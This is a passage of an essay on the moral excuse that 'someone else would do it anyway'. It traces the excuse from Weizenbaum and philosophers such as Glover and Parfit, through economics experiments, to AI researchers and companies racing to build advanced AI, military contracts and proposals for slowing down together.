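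Weizenbaum's own answer was that refusal is contagious, but under the formula, this argument at first looks weaker than he hoped. If the engineer's refusal persuades a colleague to refuse too, and someone replaces him on the same terms, his refusal has the same effect as hers. In the bad case, that adds another 8 units, and contagion helps only once it has made replacements scarce. With k at 1.2, refusing starts to do good when r falls below about 0.83, and at r = 0.5 each refusal prevents 40 units. A union, a professional code or a law could lower r much faster than one person's example could.

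The formula treats the harm the engineer does the same as the harm her replacement does, so no adjustment to r or k can capture what Williams cared about.

### Harms that people do together

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover separated the claim that someone else will do the harm from the claim that one person's share of it is too small to matter. He addressed the second claim with a story about a hundred armed bandits who find a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit eats one villager's lunch. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a hundredth of a harm counts as a hundredth, whether or not anybody can perceive it.

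That refutes the programmer who says that he wrote only a few lines of the missile's software, but not the one who says that somebody else would have written them. Glover was more sympathetic to the second claim, provided that it is true and that the act has no bad side effects. Much of the argument is then about side effects, such as influence on other people. He was also wary of refusing merely to keep one's own record clean, which can put the refuser's virtue ahead of the people who get hurt.

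Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If only the counterfactual effect of each act mattered, neither shooter would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit argued that an act that makes nothing worse by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In another of his cases, a thousand torturers each press a button that raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, and together they leave the victims in agony.

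Parfit's view is the best philosophical support for the title of Weizenbaum's Karlsruhe talk, "Not Without Us". A large weapons project can spare any one of its programmers but not all of them, and on Parfit's view each is answerable for taking part in what they do together. The view is harder to apply when several people want the same job. Both gunmen fired, but the other applicants for George's job have so far only wanted it. George can share responsibility with others under Parfit's principle only if it also covers what people are ready to do, or if the group is everyone who already works in the laboratory. The second reading seems more natural, since George would be joining those people.

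### Mice, money and social norms

Economists have studied these puzzles in experiments. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech gave students in Bonn a choice between ten euros and the life of a mouse. The animals were surplus laboratory mice that would have died without the experiment, and the researchers paid to keep alive those that the students spared. Of the students who decided alone, 46 percent took the money. Others bargained in a market where a buyer and a seller could split 20 euros if they let the seller's mouse die. In markets with one buyer and one seller, 72 percent of sellers were willing to trade for ten euros or less, compared with 76 percent in markets with seven buyers and nine sellers.

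"Someone else will" can't explain most of this result, though people often cite it as evidence of the excuse's power. Nearly all of the rise had already occurred when a seller faced a single buyer. That seller had no replacement, and the mouse lived if he walked away. Adding competitors contributed only a few more points.

Even the rise may have had little to do with markets. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir reproduced the original finding, but the traders had faced the choice repeatedly, while people deciding alone had faced it only once. When people deciding alone also chose repeatedly, the difference disappeared. A much larger 2023 project, *Competition and Moral Behavior* by Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues, pooled 45 experiments designed by separate teams, with about 18,000 participants in total. On average,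 competition made behaviour worse by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber tested a situation much closer to the excuse. They put people in groups of eight, with eight mice. Everyone chose at the same time, and all eight mice died if even one person chose the money. About 59 percent chose the money, compared with 46 percent of people who decided alone about one mouse. Participants' beliefs about their chance of making a difference explained much of the increase, and a second experiment with charitable donations showed the same pattern. The effect also grew when people repeated the experiment.

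The excuse was almost always true in those groups. If each of the other seven people had a 41 percent chance of refusing, all seven would refuse in only about one group in 500, and only then could the eighth person save any mice. As in Parfit's case, harm was done even though hardly anyone could have prevented it by choosing differently. The 41 percent who refused gave up ten euros for very little chance of saving a mouse. Some may have misjudged the odds, but it is hard to believe that all of them did, and the rest behaved as Weizenbaum and Krayer thought a person should.

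Bartling and Özdemir explicitly tested the excuse in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023). They compared how people acted when declining a selfish act would prevent it with how they acted when another participant could then do it instead. The possibility of a replacement made no clear difference where people shared a norm that the act was wrong, but where they had no such norm, more people acted selfishly if someone else could step in.

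That suggests people use the excuse mainly when they are unsure whether the act is wrong, and it may explain why Weizenbaum's comparisons with murder and rape persuaded so few weapons researchers. The profession had no settled norm against improving a guidance system, as everybody has against murder, so researchers could still use the excuse. Weizenbaum's more modest aim of making the subject respectable to debate looks well chosen, because debate is one way such a norm might form.

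Enough competition may weaken norms, though. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, first circulated in 2020, Andreas Ziegler, Giorgia Romagnoli and Theo Offerman had participants trade a good that harmed a third party. Each trader could deal in many units, as real firms do, so a trader who held back left the business to others. Moral restraint collapsed and the participants' norms weakened. The researchers identified the thought that others would trade anyway as the main cause.

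All this is evidence about when people use the excuse, not about whether they are right to use it. The mouse data would look the same if the 59 percent had reasoned correctly and the others had given up ten euros for nothing. The experimenters also fixed the chance of replacement in advance, whereas an engineer with a job offer has to estimate it and may be far too confident that someone else would take the job.

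### What Weizenbaum's critics objected to

Reviewers of *Computer Power and Human Reason* mostly did not address the excuse that someone else would do the work. They doubted that the work was harmful, or that the individual scientist was the right person to say so.

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, reviewed Weizenbaum's book in "An Unreasonable Book" (1976). He feared that moral attacks as vehement and vague as Weizenbaum's would give officials or political movements a pretext for suppressing research. Weizenbaum had written that people with a firm sense of themselves need not ask how to act, and McCarthy found this sentence menacing. He thought somebody would have to interpret it and that a priesthood would soon form to do so. Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he meant the opposite, since people who can judge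 for themselves need no priests or experts.

The two also disagreed about computer psychotherapy. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, and asked what harm it does to the patient and also to the surgeon. In mentioning the surgeon, he shared Williams's concern about George, which was what the work does to the person who performs it.

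Weizenbaum's argument about speech recognition was more factual. He had written that the sponsor of the research saw it as a step towards an automated battlefield, and he denied having written that the Defense Department paid for it in order to listen to telephone calls. He did believe that governments would use it for snooping once they had it. He pointed to a newspaper report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency was intercepting virtually all cable and telex traffic leaving the United States and sorting it by computer. He thought that only technical limits had kept the agency from doing the same with telephone calls. This was an inference, but a fair one, and an engineer needs this kind of evidence before she can put any value on H.

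Bruce Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, made a calmer and more damaging criticism. Weizenbaum said he wasn't asking people to adopt his criteria, only to have the courage to refuse to do what they felt was wrong. Buchanan observed that we don't know what another person's conscience tells him, so knowing that he has consulted it needn't make us feel any safer. He was particularly troubled by a passage in which Weizenbaum asked why the duty to protect life from certain research should have to be explained at all. Buchanan argued that the public and its representatives can't make informed decisions about scientists' work if scientists give no reasons for stopping or continuing it.

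This is right, and it counts against Weizenbaum in 1976 more than in 1986, when he gave his Karlsruhe audience plenty of reasons. It also matters for the formula, because a silent refusal leaves r unchanged, while publishing the reasons might change r by persuading the next candidate or a legislature.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) doubted that anyone could identify dangerous inventions in advance. He granted that machines able to interpret speech might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but they might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. If even the sign of H is uncertain, nobody can say what a refusal prevents, no matter who would do the work instead. This doubt has less force for a missile guidance system than for speech recognition.

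Lederberg was also one of the few critics to discuss Nazi Germany. He thought that the Nazi experience had influenced Weizenbaum's fear of treating people as machines, and that the argument was confused. He wrote that the Nazis believed in a special life force, of which their own people had more than an equal share, and did not see human beings as mere mechanisms. He added that people who study the mechanism of life are the least likely to sacrifice anyone for an ideology. His historical point is a useful correction, but his claim about scientists is not reassuring, because Hallervorden studied the mechanism of the brain and needed no ideological zeal to ask the killers for specimens.

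In a 1980 review, which Sarasin summarizes, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem argued that appeals to scientists' consciences distracted from what mattered, because the dangers lay in global structures of power and not in the technology. He took the book as an example of how naive specialists can be when they leave their own subject to improve the world.

Lem had a point about effectiveness, since two rival superpowers with large budgets will keep r high in any weapons laboratory, whatever one chemist decides. But his objection doesn't excuse the chemist. The structures of power get their weapons by hiring people, and a chemist who understands this still has to decide whether to work for them. An appeal to conscience also doesn't have to compete with politics. Weizenbaum's modest measures in Karlsruhe, such as encouraging colleagues and getting the subject onto the agenda, were political.

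Klaus Haefner, a computer scientist in Bremen who was far more hopeful about computers, raised the problem of competition in a joint interview with Weizenbaum in Der Spiegel (1987). He largely agreed with Weizenbaum about the military, but he worried about the spread of computers through offices, schools and homes, which he thought was filling a gap left by religion and education. The simplest remedy, he said, would be an agreement like the SALT treaties on nuclear arms, to slow computerization until people had found new and humane sources of meaning. But he said such an agreement was "not enforceable in a competition-oriented democracy", and no majority would vote for it. The interviewers then asked Weizenbaum about his own computer, so the published interview does not include a reply to Haefner on this point.

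Haefner had conflated two obstacles to slowing down, voters' wishes and competition. If most voters don't want to slow down, the outcome is their choice, and nobody has shown that it was inevitable. Competition is the harder obstacle, because even people who all want to slow down may each fear that the others won't. This is the replacement excuse at the scale of companies and countries, where each can say that its rivals will build the technology anyway. But Haefner's own example, the United States and the Soviet Union, counts against him. They were competing far more bitterly than any two computer firms when they signed the first SALT agreements in 1972, and each accepted limits because the other did too.

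## The same reasoning among AI researchers and companies

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made much of today's AI possible, left Google in 2023 and said that he regretted his life's work. "I console myself with the normal excuse", he told the New York Times, meaning that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Hinton didn't mention Weizenbaum, but he used nearly the same words that Weizenbaum condemned in 1972. He partly withdrew the argument by calling it an excuse, and claimed only that it consoled him.

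In 2025 an interviewer asked Hinton whether his work might have helped push humanity into a dangerous future. According to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he replied that without him things "might have been delayed a week or two", so he didn't feel that guilty.

The evidence partly supports Hinton. Several people independently worked out backpropagation, the training method he helped make famous in 1986. A Swiss group was winning image-recognition contests with neural networks in 2011, a year before Hinton and two students won a bigger one. But a week or two looks too low, because Hinton kept working on neural networks when most of his field had given up on them. If the true figure were a year, it would matter a great deal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that even an extra year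 or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Hinton had also turned down work of the kind Weizenbaum objected to. He told the Times that he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, which then paid for most American AI research. The Pentagon could easily find other professors to fund, so he could have used the excuse that someone else would do the work then too.

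### Better us than them

AI companies usually make the worse-replacement argument. They say that their work makes the outcome better, and rarely that it makes no difference. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with several others that December. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic. In its published constitution for Claude, the company makes the same kind of bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier.

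Amodei (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, drawing on his own career rather than on Weizenbaum. He says the chance of disaster from AI depends on developers' choices rather than being fixed. In his view, whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers chose, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers trained it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Since several companies can build such models, he argues, a careful company can reduce the danger by building its own well and by changing how the others build theirs.

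Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and his best example is recruitment. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concludes that Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company.

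This is a better argument than the one George the chemist heard. George could do good only by being less zealous than his replacement, whereas Anthropic claims to make its rivals more careful as well. Amodei also says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei concedes that a leading company, though it has more influence on the others, also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example induces others to race towards superintelligence too. He considers that a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. The industry's history partly supports him. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google and Anthropic as an alternative to OpenAI, and each added a competitor that the others can cite as a reason to carry on. A company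 that enters the field to be the less harmful builder also makes it more likely that, if another company stopped, someone would take its place. Amodei's comparison has to include that effect, but nobody can check it by observing a world without Anthropic.

Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Only the first claim depends on what others would do. If AI is safe and beneficial when built carefully, Anthropic needs no excuse for building it.

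### Who took the military work

Military contracts offer a more practical test of this reasoning, because outsiders can often see who refused and what happened next. In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven to pick out objects in drone footage with AI, and Google joined. When Google's employees found out, about 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to leave, and around a dozen resigned. The signers wrote that Google should not be in the business of war. They didn't cite Weizenbaum, but they directly answered the excuse that someone else would do the work, writing that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon made the contract no less risky for Google. That part of their answer was more about Google's reputation than about the people the drones could harm.

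Anyone who had said that somebody else would do Google's work on Maven was right. Google announced in June 2018 that it would let the contract lapse the following March. Anduril, a new weapons company, was working on Maven by then, and by the end of 2019 the data company Palantir, which was keener on the work than Google, had taken over Google's part. Palantir's Maven software grew well beyond drone footage, and in 2024 the company won a contract for it worth up to $480 million.

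The protest changed Google for a while. The company published principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. In October 2018 it left the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to ten billion dollars, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit those principles. Employees at Microsoft and Amazon also wrote protest letters that year, but both companies kept their military business.

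Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Two of its senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that countries were competing for global leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. This is also the worse-replacement argument, applied to countries instead of engineers, and they too did not mention Weizenbaum. In December 2025 the Defense Department opened an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

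The fastest replacement came in February 2026. Anthropic had a contract worth up to 200 million dollars with the US Defense Department, and Claude ran on classified networks. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" give them up. On 27 February, about an hour before the department's deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. Anthropic later challenged Hegseth's declaration in court.

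OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes. It said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, although its published wording on weapons applied only where law or policy already required human control. After several days of criticism, it added more explicit language on surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Anthropic's refusal therefore probably changed the terms somewhat, even though OpenAI replaced it the same evening. It is much harder to tell how far those terms restrain the department.

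Anthropic also had different kinds of reasons for its two exceptions. It opposed mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, which is a judgment about the end. Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models weren't reliable enough, and he offered to help improve them. Weizenbaum would have recognized this objection as instrumental reason, since it disappears once the weapon works, and by the standard of his Karlsruhe talk, Anthropic had agreed to nearly everything.

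The replacement was so quick partly because the department had prepared for it by signing similar contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's company xAI in July 2025. In an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI argued that the department was using each company's fear that another would give in, and that this could work only while none of them knew where the others stood. Their argument is close to Weizenbaum's call for a profession to refuse, though they reached it without him, and it did not stop OpenAI from signing.

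### Resigning and staying

Philbrick (2026) recounts in a Slate newsletter that Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, had joined from OpenAI earlier in 2026 because Anthropic had a reputation for caring more about safety. He resigned on 8 September. According to Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, he didn't want to take part in an industry-wide rush to build AI that improves itself, and he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

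Like Krayer's, this reason is about taking part, and it would hold even if Anthropic moved just as fast without him. He doesn't cite Weizenbaum for it. Anthropic can presumably hire another specialist, but Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within a day and dozens of politicians called for new safety rules, which wouldn't have happened if he had resigned quietly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct", but he stayed at the company. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a person whose job is to make models safe can think both that the race is reckless and that the company would be more dangerous without him. Still, Thompson finds it strange that so many people in the industry keep building what they fear. He imagines a future species concluding that they were "poisoned by the conviction that they had no choice". In Karlsruhe,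 Weizenbaum had called this sense of powerlessness a mental illness.

By July, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. Like people who use the replacement excuse, the signatories start from the fact that others would carry on, but they use it to argue for an agreement. Thompson observes that most of them also went back to work. In *The Other AIs* (2026), Houser is more suspicious of such warnings and argues that talk about what a future AI might decide to do distracts people from what its makers are choosing to do now.

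On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a statement organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety called the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had argued then that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

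Amodei's essay appeared twelve days after the statement and addresses the charge of racing, whether or not he meant it as a reply. He says the point of the Race to the Top is to set an example, not to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. This explains Anthropic's intentions, but the critics also worried about how its rivals respond when it pulls ahead.

### A delay of six weeks

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had chosen on its own to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. In the passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei gives better security for the model and better alignment as the reasons. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies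 are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the effect on the world would be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's modelling put the median delay to dangerous capabilities at 2 to 3 days, and thinks this is slightly too low. The calculation assumes that Anthropic postpones the training run but continues its research, so its researchers keep looking for better methods with the models they already have and can use whatever they find in the January run.

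To see how six weeks can shrink to a few days, suppose the new AI model would have made research 6 percent faster. Going without it for 42 days then loses 6 percent of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days. The group's model is more elaborate than this. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to study a rule that would make companies wait before using a new AI model for AI research. It gives the same kind of explanation for a related result: research carries on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

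Repeating a delay makes a larger difference. Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the waiting rule applied throughout the period of rapid progress.

The figure of 2 to 3 days doesn't show that refusing is useless, because it describes one company postponing one training run while it and its competitors go on with their research. A joint refusal would stop the research that makes up for the delay, and the estimate doesn't cover how much time that would gain. It also leaves out any influence on other companies and any safety that Anthropic gains by using the six weeks well. Lifland himself wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an international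 agreement.

The companies have at least begun to discuss joint limits. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures, but warned that loss does not reflect later training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help less than other measures, partly because companies could game it. Although none of this is an agreement, a company that can see its rivals' figures has less need to guess whether they would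 take advantage of its restraint.

### Los Alamos instead of Berlin

Recent writers who ask why people build what they fear often turn to the scientists who raced Hitler, not the ones who worked for him. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the physicists' reasons. He draws on Rhodes, not Weizenbaum, but finds much the same excuses. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, warned that the bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might be unable to use it. They then said that Germany might be building one, and that the best reply would be to threaten it with a similar weapon.

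James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project, concluded in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was inevitable. Weizenbaum called that kind of belief a tranquilizer of the conscience, but it didn't calm Chadwick, who started taking sleeping pills and told an interviewer 28 years later that he had never stopped.

Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, people are extremely likely to build it, for some of the same reasons. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound responsibility. These views can both be true, because the project needed physicists even though it could have done without almost any one of them. Weizenbaum made the same point about programmers.

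Comparing AI developers to the scientists of the Manhattan Project rather than to those of Nazi Germany makes the developers look better. Hallervorden's defence was bad, but Frisch and Peierls had a serious one, because Hitler was about the worst person who could have had the bomb. In this comparison, the German scientists become the "someone else" of the excuse. An AI company that uses it therefore assumes that it has a rival as dangerous as Nazi Germany, and it should have to show that this is true. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course altogether.

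Unlike the German comparison, this one also raises the question of what people do when their reason for building something disappears. The Allied physicists sincerely feared a German bomb, though Heisenberg and his colleagues had told Speer in 1942 not to expect one soon. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had no bomb programme. An earlier essay in Common Dreams calls him the only scientist who resigned from the project on ethical grounds.
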